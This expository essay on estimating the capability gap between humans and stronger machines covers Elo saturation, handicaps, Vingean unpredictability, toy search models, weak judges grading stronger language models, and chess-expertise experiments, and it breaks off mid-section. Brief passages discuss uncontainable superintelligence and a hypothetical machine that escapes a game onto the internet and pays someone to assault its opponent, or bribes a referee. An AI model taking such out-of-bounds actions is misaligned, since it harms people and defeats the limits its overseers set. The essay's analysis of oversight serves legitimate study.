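# Estimating how much stronger a machine is than a human in open-ended strategic domains

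## What it means to measure the gap between a human and a stronger machine

A person who loses every game to a machine learns that the machine is stronger, but very little about how much stronger. A somewhat better opponent and a vastly better one can both win ten games out of ten, and the loser may not be able to tell them apart. Measuring the gap requires another result that would differ depending on whether the machine was somewhat or vastly better.

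The gap to be measured is relative capability, or how much better one agent does than another at the same task under stated conditions. The conditions are part of the definition because changing them can change the result considerably. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports results for two versions of AlphaGo, the program that beat the European Go champion 5–0. One version ran on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and the other ran on a network with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The larger version won 77% of its games against the smaller. An estimate of how much stronger AlphaGo is than a given person is therefore incomplete without the hardware and thinking time.

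The margin of defeat is a poor guide to how much stronger the machine is. The mathematician Claude Shannon observed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that a player who never errs has no use for a big advantage, since a tiny one wins just as surely. In AlphaGo's self-play training, a win earned +1 and a loss −1, regardless of the margin. Someone who loses to such a program by a point or two may never have been close to winning.

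### Breadth, depth and evaluation

An agent that chooses moves by looking ahead can be better than another in several ways. It can have greater search breadth, which means it considers more alternative actions at each step, or greater search depth, which means it follows the consequences of an action more steps ahead. It can also be better at evaluation, which means judging how good a position is when the search stops. It needs this skill because the search nearly always stops before the game ends.

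The simple chess evaluation in Shannon's paper counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, subtracts the opponent's total, and makes small corrections for weak pawns and for the number of moves each side has available. The program scores each of its moves by the position after the opponent's most damaging reply, then picks the move with the highest score. Shannon warned that the count makes sense only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is a queen ahead for a single move, and a program that stops there will badly misjudge the position.

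Looking further ahead takes much more computation because the number of possible lines of play multiplies with every turn. Silver and colleagues put the number of legal moves at about 35 in a typical chess position and about 250 in Go. Four turns, two by each player, therefore allow about 1.5 million lines of play in chess (35^4) and 3.9 billion in Go (250^4). A whole game, at roughly 80 turns for chess and 150 for Go, allows about 10^123 and 10^360. Shannon assumed 30 legal moves and 40 moves by each side in chess, and arrived at 10^120. He calculated that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

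This arithmetic makes raw speed a weak indicator of strength. A chess machine that considers every legal move and becomes ten times faster gains only about two thirds of one extra turn of depth. Narrowing the search gains far more: an agent that considers just three moves at each turn can look about thirteen turns ahead instead of four with the same 1.5 million lines, though it may leave out the best move. The number of positions a machine examines therefore doesn't show how strong it is. AlphaGo used one neural network to pick out promising moves and another to evaluate positions, and according to Silver and colleagues it examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match against the European Go champion than IBM's Deep Blue did in its chess match against Garry Kasparov.

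A domain is open-ended if its possible actions are too many or too ill-defined for the human judge to list. Noughts and crosses is not open-ended. It has 255,168 possible games, and a child can learn never to lose, so even the best possible machine can then only draw. Shannon chose chess partly because the problem is "sharply defined", both in its allowed moves and in the goal of checkmate, but chess is open-ended in the sense that a beginner can list every legal move in a position but not the lines of play that follow. Go is even more open-ended in this sense.

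In a negotiation or a business plan, nobody can list all the options, because no rulebook limits them. A negotiator can change the price, bring in a third party, wait, disclose something, or redefine what the talks are about. The parties may also disagree afterwards about who did well. The statistician L. J. Savage thought planning everything in advance suited only "small worlds", which a planner could enumerate. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) quotes him as writing that planning even a picnic this way is beyond us, and so is playing chess. Chess still differs from negotiation for someone judging a stronger machine, because the loser of a chess game can replay it and find that every winning move was legally open to both sides, whereas the loser of a negotiation may never find out which option beat him.

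### The Elo formula and the trouble with winning everything

Games do at least produce scores, and the usual way to turn scores into a gap is the rating system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. An Elo rating is a number fitted to game results so that differences between ratings predict expected scores, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. In the form now most common, a player's expected score is

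E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's. Take a player who is 200 points stronger than the opponent. D is −200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. For a player 400 points stronger E is 1/1.1, or 0.909, and for one 800 points stronger it is 1/1.01, or 0.990. Another way to put the rule is that every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Only differences matter, so the formula would work equally well if every player in the pool gained 1,000 points overnight.

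The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table based on a slightly different curve, which diverges a little from this one at large gaps. The last column below gives the chance that the stronger player wins ten games in a row, assuming that games are independent and ignoring draws.

| Rating gap | Expected score, formula | Expected score, FIDE table | Chance of a 10–0 sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
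| 200 | 0.760 | 0.76 | 6% |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.92 | 39% |
| 800 | 0.990 | 1.00 | 91% |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 99% |

Past a certain gap in strength, win rates saturate near 100% and barely change as the gap grows. The first 400 Elo points of superiority raise the expected score from 0.5 to 0.909, while going from 800 to 1,200 raises it by less than one percentage point. A 10–0 result is therefore decent evidence against a gap as small as 200 points, but it barely distinguishes 800 from 1,200 and cannot distinguish 1,200 from 3,000.

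Even hundreds of games give an imprecise estimate of the gap when one side wins almost all of them. The single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. If those programs had been one opponent, the score would imply a gap of about 1,080 points under the Elo formula. A second loss would have cut the estimate to about 960, and winning every game would have made it infinite. Near an even score, by contrast, one extra win in 495 games shifts the estimate by less than a point and a half.

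FIDE's regulations acknowledge this problem. They call the rating difference for a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and enter 800 as a notional figure. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) gives an example from the chess statistician Jeff Sonas in which a grandmaster rated 2650 plays an amateur rated 1900. The table puts the grandmaster's expected score at 100%, so a win doesn't change the grandmaster's rating and adds no information about the players' relative strength. In rapid and blitz chess, FIDE does not rate games between players 600 or more points apart if one of them is above a set rating (*Table of changes R&B Rating Regulations*, 2024).

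Sonas found 199 games from January 2022 to April 2023 in which players rated between 2600 and 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 96.5%, somewhat less than the table would suggest. Ratings have other failures too, but even with a perfect formula, the expected score would saturate as it approached 100%.

It is hard to picture how much the gap between two players can grow once the stronger one always wins. Shannon estimated that a player who picks legal moves at random would beat Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion, about once in 10^75 games. Taken literally, the Elo formula would make that a gap of 30,000 points, though no one could ever play enough games to confirm it.

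### Getting the score away from 100%

The most direct remedy is a handicap, also called odds, which gives the stronger side a stated disadvantage such as a missing piece, extra stones for the opponent or less time. Silver and colleagues used one because AlphaGo had won almost every even game against other programs, so those results barely distinguished its opponents. When the opponents received four free moves at the start of each game, AlphaGo won 77% against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. By the Elo formula, its remaining advantages were roughly 210, 315 and 800 points.

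Four stones were still too few to make any of these contests level. If the experimenters had kept adding stones, they would eventually have reached the break-even handicap, at which each side scores 50%. Near that point, each game adds the most information to the estimate, and the result is in units that players understand, such as a number of stones or a particular piece. Most of the evidence of this kind between people and machines comes from chess matches in which the machine starts without a piece and Go matches with handicap stones. However, each unit applies to only one game, and converting stones into rating points, or a knight into minutes on the clock, requires further experiments. Playing from a position with a missing piece is also not quite the same task as the one in which the machine showed its superiority.

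A handicap can also reach its limit before the match is even. *AlphaDDA* (Fujita, 2021) modifies AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that plays several board games, so that it weakens itself during play. One version runs fewer simulations, or trial passes through the possible continuations, when its own evaluation favours it. In Connect4, it runs 200 simulations per move in an even position and, with the settings Fujita chose, only 7 once it evaluates the game as certainly won. Because the weakening varies from move to move, the method does not yield a single break-even figure, but it did bring wins and losses close to balance against several other programs. It failed against a player who moved at random, because the program was too strong even at its weakest.

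When a human would lose every game against a machine, intermediate opponents can link the two. An amateur may score 24% against a player rated 200 points higher, who scores 24% against a player another 200 points higher, and five such steps span 1,000 points without any single score near 100%. Fujita's Connect4 ratings form a similar chain, with AlphaZero at 1978, two tree-search programs at 1731 and 1506, a simpler search program at 1355 and a random player at about 931. The rating formula gives the stronger program in each neighbouring pair an expected score of between 70% and 92%, but gives AlphaZero 99.8% against the random player. The method assumes that advantages add up along the chain, which they may not if one player's style happens to match up badly against another's. It is also weaker for comparing machines with people, because no person has had a FIDE rating above Magnus Carlsen's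 peak of 2882, and every link beyond that relies on games between machines.

The performance rating uses the same idea. It is the Elo rating at which a player's score in an event would be the expected score. Suppose a player scores 7½ out of 10 against opponents who average 2400. FIDE's table assigns 193 points to a 75% score, so the performance rating is 2593. This works for a machine or a handicapped machine as well as for a person, as long as it doesn't win every game. The table assigns a notional 800 points to a perfect score, so a machine that won all ten games would get a performance rating of 3200. The same machine would get 2300 if it beat ten opponents who average 1500. The 900-point difference comes entirely from the choice of opponents, so neither rating measures the machine's strength.

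A judge can also compare the human's and the machine's play with an outside standard instead of having them play each other. In a game, the ideal standard is perfect play. Shannon explained that every chess position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw with best play, and that a function giving the right answer for each position would let a machine play perfectly by looking one move ahead. It would also let a judge count how often each player turns a won position into a drawn or lost one. Such a function exists for Nim, a game played with piles of matches, and is simple enough that engineers built a machine around it. Nobody has one for chess as a whole, so the judge must rely on a very strong program's evaluations, which are only estimates.

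Outside games, the standard may be money earned, forecast accuracy, or the time a skilled person would need for the same job. The tasks must also be hard enough to test the stronger side. If the person and the machine both get every item right, the test can't measure the gap between them, just as two sound players of noughts and crosses will always draw, however much they differ in other skills.

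## Theory: what a weaker observer can infer about a stronger player

Scores, handicaps and outside standards all measure a machine by its results. A judge can also study its moves, but there is a well-known argument that a weaker judge cannot predict them all. A chess player who knew which move Deep Blue would make in every position could make the same moves and play as well as Deep Blue. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict all its moves. This includes its own programmers, who gave up that ability when they built a program better than themselves.

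The idea is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, a wiki that covers AI safety, reprints his account of how the editor John Campbell turned down a story about superhuman intelligence because neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Another Arbital page, *Vinge's Principle*, limits the argument to domains too complicated to play perfectly. This excludes noughts and crosses, where a practised child can play perfectly and so has no stronger opponent to predict.

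Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the argument into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. The proof shows only that a person can't predict every decision. A person may still predict most of them, and even a beginner can usually guess that a chess program will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy acknowledges that statistical prediction can beat chance.

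The argument also depends on the predictor having limited time. A reader of the page on Vinge's Principle objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on computational limits, answers a similar point by noting that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks might come to understand human civilisation, but no such ant has ever existed. The argument therefore applies to people who must think unaided and in a reasonable time. A judge who can consult another strong chess program can predict much more.

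An observer's surprise does not reliably measure how much stronger a player is. Yampolskiy offers the rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent, which would let a judge infer relative capability from surprise, but the rule fails in simple cases. A common measure of surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the observer gave to what happened. If a beginner gives each of 35 legal moves the same probability, every move scores log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits, whether it came from a world champion or a die roll. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that an agent less competent than people can still be unpredictable if it searches where people have difficulty looking.

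### Predicting the result without the moves

The result of a game can be much easier to predict than the moves. *Belief in Intelligence*, from Read the Sequences, gives the example of a weak player watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. The observer can only guess the move that looks best to them, so in any given position they would make the same guess for either player. Believing that Kasparov is better does not affect these guesses, but it raises the probability the observer gives to a Kasparov win, and the result of the game tests that belief.

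Arbital makes the contrast clearer with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the observer assigns a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The observer therefore makes the same prediction about either player's next move, but expects a far better result against RandomBlue. An unexpected move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something better than the moves the observer thought likely, while an unexpected move from RandomBlue suggests that it has drawn a bad move by chance.

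RandomBlue's strength depends on who assigns the probabilities to its moves. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, an essay about the same thought experiment, noted that Kasparov's forecasts would produce a very strong random player. An observer who knew nothing and gave every move the same chance would produce Shannon's random mover, which would practically never beat a champion.

Standard decision theory has trouble describing an observer who is surer of a game's result than of its moves. The theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an omniscient reasoner who knows its future self will act rationally can also predict exactly what it will do. A real observer lacks the computing power to derive a belief about the result from beliefs about single moves, and has to form it some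 other way.

*Belief in Intelligence* also gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but confidently expects to arrive, because the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads. This helps with prediction more than measurement, because the visitor would expect the same result from an average driver as from the best driver in the city. Confidence in the result saturates just as win rates do, and only a harder task, such as catching a flight after leaving very late, would separate the two drivers.

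Unpredictable steps towards a predictable result are evidence that something is steering, but they don't show how well it steers. Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* thought it unremarkable that an observer can predict Kasparov's win without predicting his moves. They pointed out that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom by a path nobody can calculate, and that a thermostat holds a room at 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will come on. Another reader replied that the odds of every bounce are enough to work out where the pinball ends up, whereas the odds the observer gives to each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict his win unless the observer also knows he is trying to win. The thermostat is a stronger objection because it does steer. The evidence that Kasparov steers better than other masters is his record against them.

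An observer can sometimes recognise great ability without seeing a track record or even knowing the goal. Arbital describes a hypothetical giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could see that it moves energy efficiently and infer that its builders were very capable, without knowing what the machine is for. However, the engineer can do this only because pipes and cables are familiar.

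### Rich domains and options nobody thought of

To predict a result, an observer needs some idea of which results are possible. The Arbital wiki defines a domain as rich relative to an observer if two conditions hold. First, the space of strategies is too large and irregular for the observer to search for all the best ones. Second, the known rules of the domain give no easy way to set absolute limits on what can happen or what an agent can achieve. Chess meets the first condition for every human player. It largely fails the second as long as play stays on the board, because even the most skilled player cannot move twice in a row.

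An agent is cognitively uncontainable if the observer cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind, and so cannot predict precisely what it can and cannot do. Yudkowsky's example is a novice playing against a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over.

Strong cognitive uncontainability arises when the agent relies on facts that the observer doesn't know. An 11th-century person asked how to cool a house might suggest running river water over nearby surfaces. They would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas.

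Inspecting a stronger player's plans doesn't always show how strong the player is. A chess player who missed a good move can often see why it was good once it is on the board, and so learns something about the opponent's strength. An 11th-century judge shown a sketch of an air conditioner learns nothing from it, and might rank its author below someone who proposed a bigger water channel. But the judge could run the air conditioner and feel the room get cooler, so judging by results still works if the results come soon enough and the judge can recognise them.

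Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues for the claim in its title on the grounds that most things in the world affect many others. Even a chess game becomes rich once it takes place in a real room, where a player could annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or swap pieces while nobody is looking. The page is an unfinished draft and offers a cautious default more than a proof. It recommends that people assume a substantial chance that a superintelligence can't be contained, unless its options are extremely narrow. It also concedes that not every effect is usable. A pebble thrown on Earth has a gravitational influence on the Moon, but no agent could plausibly use it to control anything there.

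### Limits that still hold

Physics sets the firmest limits on what a stronger player can do. Yampolskiy quotes the example that no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. That limit is absolute but narrow, because it rules out only one way of getting gold, and an agent could still buy some. Most contests between people and machines also take place far from any physical limit, so knowing the limit does little to narrow an estimate of the gap.

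Limits on computation constrain planners less than they seem to. The computation needed to solve many planning problems exactly grows very rapidly with the size of the problem, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that the theorems often concern exact solutions in the worst case, while a planner can usually settle for a nearly optimal one. The standard example is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Researchers have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

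That last figure also means that no future planner can shorten the tour by more than 0.05%. A judge can therefore bound the gap without being able to imagine the better route. But the bound holds only for the task as stated, and wouldn't apply to an agent that could drop some of the cities or send the goods another way. Similarly, a fixed budget of money or computing time limits what an agent can do only if the agent cannot get more by earning, borrowing or persuasion.

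A game that people can play perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, sets the tightest limit on a machine's advantage. Yudkowsky notes that this limit too depends on keeping the machine inside the game, and imagines a machine that gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch the opponent. The research group AI Impacts describes the opposite extreme, tasks so difficult that no intelligent being can do them well, such as pinball. On these tasks, a large difference in intelligence may make little difference to the score.

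The claim that almost all real-world domains are rich is most convincing for tasks that involve other people and have loose rules, and least convincing where someone can fix the task and enforce its boundaries. Whether real conflicts belong to the first group is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how much an agent gains from options its opponent never considered.

### A toy model of search breadth

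A hypothetical example shows why that gain is hard to estimate. Suppose a judge thinks of 10 plans and a machine generates 1,000, all drawn at random from the same pool, and each picks its best. The machine's advantage depends on how quality varies across the pool.

| Distribution of plan quality | Average best of 10 | Average best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.5 | 3.2 |
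| Pareto, exponent 2 and minimum 1 | 5.7 | 56 |

In a normal distribution (the bell curve), very good plans become rare so quickly that widening the search soon adds little. Going from 10 plans to 1,000 improves the average best plan by 1.7 standard deviations, and going on to a million adds only another 1.6. In a Pareto distribution where the chance that a plan is better than x is 1/x², one plan in 100 is better than 10 and one in 10,000 is better than 100. The average best of n plans is then roughly √(πn), so a search 100 times as wide finds a plan about ten times as good. A few enormous values pull these averages up, but the median best plan also rises about tenfold, from 3.9 with 10 plans to 38 with 1,000.

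The judge sees only the 10 plans they thought of, which reveal very little about the best plan in 1,000. In the Pareto case, there is a 90% chance that none of the judge's plans has a value above 10, while the machine's 1,000 plans almost certainly include one that does. A careful judge might notice that the 10 values are skewed, but the difference could be harder to detect. Suppose 99 plans in 100 follow the bell curve and the other is enormously better, as an air conditioner is better than river water for cooling a room. Nine times out of ten, the judge would see only ordinary plans and estimate the machine's advantage at 1.7 standard deviations.

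The model treats plans as independent, but an agent's ideas are often variations on each other, so 1,000 plans may be worth far fewer independent ones. The machine may also draw on a pool of plans that the judge has no access to, which would make its advantage larger. The model also assumes perfect evaluation. If quality is normally distributed and the machine's evaluations contain random errors as large as the spread in quality, the plan it picks from 1,000 averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, not 3.2, and it needs about 40 plans to match 10 perfectly judged ones. The model includes no opponent who responds to the plans. Better plans may not bring better results either, since a modest plan may be enough to win. The figure of 10 is arbitrary, and experiments are needed to find out how many options people really consider.

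### A toy model of search depth

A difference in search depth can mislead the judge even more, because a better choice can look like a mistake. Suppose a player can either win a pawn at once or give up a rook and win the opponent's queen on the fourth step. With Shannon's piece values, the first option scores +1 and the second scores −5 + 9 = +4. A judge who looks four steps ahead sees that the sacrifice is better by 3 points. A judge who looks only three steps ahead scores it at −5 and concludes that a machine that chose it made a 6-point mistake.

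More generally, suppose a plan loses c immediately and gains b after k steps. A judge who looks fewer than k steps ahead scores it at −c. Neither b nor k appears in that score, so the judge cannot tell whether the gain is 9 or 900, or whether the machine sees one step further than the judge or 20.

The judge in this model only counts pieces. Good players also consider an exposed king or an active bishop, and they often suspect that a sacrifice is sound before they can calculate it. The model also assumes that the sacrifice is certain to work, but the machine's search has a limit too, and the sacrifice may lose one step beyond it. Most importantly, the model leaves out what the judge already knows about the machine.

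Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient relative to a person if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy that person can think of. Anyone short of a grandmaster with hours to think should presume that a modern chess program is efficient relative to them, and take an odd-looking move as a sign that they have missed something. The page does not presume that the program is efficient relative to every human player, because some of its apparent mistakes may be real. It does not presume that corporations are efficient either, since they can persist for years in errors that many investors have noticed. Judges should presume that a machine is efficient only when its results in the domain justify it. If they do so too early, they will excuse real blunders, but if they never do, they will count some of the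 best plans as mistakes.

### When a weaker judge can rank stronger players

Weaker judges can nevertheless get rankings right. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the chess program Crafty to score world champions by how much worse their moves were, on average, than the program's preferred moves. ChessBase's *Computers choose* acknowledges that Crafty may have been weaker than some of the champions, but argues that small errors cancel out over more than 37,000 positions. ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* presents later work in which the rankings stayed the same at different search depths. Deeper search makes a program stronger, so this suggests that a better judge would have produced much the same order.

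Averaging only cancels random errors. The depth model always undervalues plans with distant payoffs, so more positions would only make the judge more confident in the wrong estimate. Crafty probably succeeded because it could evaluate most of the champions' moves correctly. A player far stronger than Crafty would be scored lower every time it found a better move than Crafty's.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, give a formula for how far a judge's own ability limits its judgment. They model a language model that grades answers without an answer key as one that privately solves each problem and checks whether the answer agrees with its own. If the judge solves a share c of problems that each have k possible answers, the chance that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one, with ties counting half, is at most

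½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

With four possible answers, a judge that solves 70% of the problems reaches 0.8. A judge that solves 25% is guessing at both solving and judging, and gets 0.5. Chen and colleagues call the formula an upper bound because a judge and the model it grades may make the same mistake. In their tests, judges did no better than chance on research mathematics but were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science. They restrict the formula to problems that have a single correct answer and are no easier to check than to solve. The formula would underestimate how well a judge can recognize a checkmate, which is much easier to verify than to find.

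A judge can also be useful on problems it cannot solve. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a language model compared pairs of answers, one of which had benefited from a user's feedback. It preferred that answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could have made the improvement unaided and 72.2% of the time where it could not, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

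The accuracy of a weaker observer's estimates also depends on the form of the question. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports tests in which strong language models from an earlier half-year judged 16 later ones. Comparing answers in pairs predicted the later models' performance better than giving each answer an absolute score. The two methods differed in squared error by a median of 0.78, while switching to another strong judge from the same period changed the error by a median of only 0.30. However, pairwise judgments saturate in the same way as win rates.

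## Experiments on how people search and judge moves

The judge in the toy model of search breadth thought of ten plans. Chess players consider about half that many moves. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) describes experiments from 1938 to 1943 in which de Groot showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud until they had chosen a move. In the position he used most, White had 56 legal moves. The 19 players examined an average of 4.8 first moves each, and together they examined only 22. In three other positions, with 35 to 40 legal moves, the averages ranged from 3.3 to 5.6.

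The players spent much of their time returning to the same few moves. A typical player started calculating afresh about nine times, but from only four or five different first moves. The toy model also drew its plans at random, whereas these players had discarded most of the legal moves before calculating anything. The number of options someone considers therefore means little unless the judge also knows how good the selection was.

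### Grandmasters thinking aloud

De Groot found that stronger players did not calculate deeper, as he had expected them to. He compared five grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, with five experts, who were strong players below master level. The longest line each player calculated averaged 6.8 moves for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts, counting both sides' moves. The grandmasters considered an average of 4.2 first moves and the experts 3.4. The grandmasters took 9.6 minutes and the experts 12.8. Yet four of the five grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won the game, and none of the experts did.

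*Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) cites retrospective Elo ratings of 2620 to 2690 for de Groot's five grandmasters and matches his experts to modern players rated between 2000 and 2200. With a rating gap of around 500, the Elo formula predicts that the stronger player will score about 95% of the available points. Yet the two groups differed very little in how broadly and deeply they searched.

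De Groot's explanation was that experience lets a master see at once what a position is about and evaluate it more accurately. To test this, he showed one player at each of four levels chess positions for 2 to 15 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the positions from memory. Euwe and de Groot, who represented the masters, each earned 93% of the available points over 14 positions. An expert earned 68% and a weaker club player 51%. The drop from master to expert is large, but the experiment tested only one person at each level, and de Groot was both its designer and one of its subjects.

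The small sample also weakens the finding about depth. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* (2022) lists the sample size, the statistics and the choice of participants among the criticisms of de Groot's work. The experts' longest lines ranged from 3 to 10 steps, and the grandmasters' from 5 to 10. With that much variation and five players in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of two or three steps.

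Players who think aloud may also leave out part of their search. Alekhine gave little more than a brief summary of his thoughts, and de Groot assumed that intuition had filled in a good deal. Another grandmaster, Salo Flohr, found it hard to talk while he thought. If the best players leave out more of what they see, counts based on what they say will understate their search.

### What larger samples found

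Gobet repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players in four groups of 12, using the same position and allowing up to 30 minutes.

| Group | Mean Elo | First moves considered | Mean depth, in steps | Positions examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2317 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 58 |
| Experts | 2101 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 58 |
| Class A | 1903 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 57 |
| Class B | 1699 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 34 |

Mean search depth rose with strength, by about 0.6 steps for every 200 Elo points, although only masters and class B players differed clearly from each other. Masters considered half as many first moves as class A players, so a judge who took a wide search as a sign of strength would have ranked those two groups in the wrong order. The differences in the number of positions examined were too small, given the spread within groups, to count as evidence of anything.

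The longest line in the experiment, 23 steps, came from a class A player, while no master went beyond 14. Gobet suggests that the class A player didn't know when to stop, perhaps because he couldn't evaluate the positions he was reaching and had to keep going until he arrived at a very simple endgame.

Differences in mean search depth explained only about 19% of the variance in the quality of the moves players chose. Elo ratings explained 29%, and still explained 18% after Gobet controlled for depth and the number of positions examined. He concludes that search alone cannot account for the choice of move, and that recognising familiar patterns probably plays an important role. His evidence for the role of pattern recognition is indirect, since he did not measure it separately.

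Very strong players can search less than weaker masters. Gobet summarises an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which players had ten minutes to find a move in sharp tactical positions. Masters rated around 2200 examined 52 positions to an average depth of 5.1 moves, while an international master and a grandmaster, both stronger, averaged 23 positions and a depth of 3.6 moves. Gobet's explanation is that knowledge has opposite effects on search. Recognising familiar patterns helps players find good sequences of moves, which makes it easier to look further ahead, but it also helps them judge how good a position is, which makes looking ahead less necessary.

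These results depended heavily on the positions used. In de Groot and Gobet's position, a player with enough knowledge can establish White's decisive advantage without looking more than nine steps ahead in any line, so the task was too easy to show how far stronger players could search. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used more complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper, faster and through more positions. The figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times those of earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that previous research had "vastly underestimated" how much experts can search.

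Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, used de Groot's method with 22 players and two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than experts and class A players, and both groups searched substantially faster than players in the older studies. Connors and colleagues nevertheless found that the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions about pattern recognition. The two findings are compatible if players search hard only when they need to. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) examines that possibility using a large set of online games and, as its title indicates, finds that players spend more time on moves where further calculation is worth more.

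Extra thought also helps most when the position is hard. *Intuition in chess* (2023) describes an experiment by Moxley and colleagues in which players had five minutes to improve on the first move they proposed. Stronger players proposed better first moves, and in complex positions players at every level tended to find a better move with more time. However, players usually spend a couple of minutes taking in the position before proposing a move, so even the first move wasn't a snap judgment.

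How broadly and deeply a person searches varies, so a judge cannot measure it once and compare it with a machine's search. The number of positions examined can be as poor a guide to strength in people as it is in machines.

### Planning depth in a simpler game

Chess makes it hard to separate deeper search from better knowledge, because masters have spent years acquiring both. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game that participants had not played before. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are almost as simple as those of noughts and crosses, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions.

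Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred what players were thinking from their moves instead of asking them. They used a search program that gives every position a rough score by counting features such as three pieces in a row, then repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. It drops moves that score badly. It also adds random error to its scores and sometimes overlooks a feature, as a person would. For each player, the researchers adjusted the program's settings until its choices resembled the player's, and took the length of its preferred line as the player's planning depth.

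The fitted program predicted 40.8% of people's moves in games it had not been fitted to, far better than chance. When 30 observers who knew the game tried to tell its moves from human ones, they were right only 55.4% of the time. The program's search also moderately matched where players looked on the board. These results are reasonable evidence that people search in a similar way, although a program can imitate human moves without choosing them the way people do.

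Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session, or roughly one step in all, and they overlooked features less often. Their playing strength rose by about 90 Elo points, enough to raise a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 63%. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer of these lapses of attention. Players' evaluation, meaning how well they weighted the features, got slightly worse.

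The players had only five sessions to learn what good positions look like, whereas chess players need years to build up their store of patterns. That difference may explain why this result looks like the opposite of de Groot's. Evaluation did improve, along with depth and attention, among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games of a mobile version, but their evaluation started out worse than the laboratory players', so they had more room to improve. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the experiment, places it in the long debate over whether expertise comes mainly from pattern recognition or from looking ahead, and describes the game as relatively simple.

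In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had more time, but they didn't play any better. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more features at the longest time limit, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

The absolute depths call for more caution than the changes in depth. The program fitted players best with a depth of 4 to 6 steps, which is more than the players reported or earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that only the first few moves of such a plan are concrete, and that the program often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing.

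The value of an extra step of planning also varies widely. In four-in-a-row, one extra step was worth about 36 Elo points. In Gobet's chess data, one extra step of mean depth went with a difference of about 330 points, though most of that may have come from stronger players' greater knowledge. Knowing exactly how much further a machine looks ahead therefore gives no general way to estimate the rating gap.

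### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

A person who can't find a strong move might still understand it when a stronger player makes it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions.

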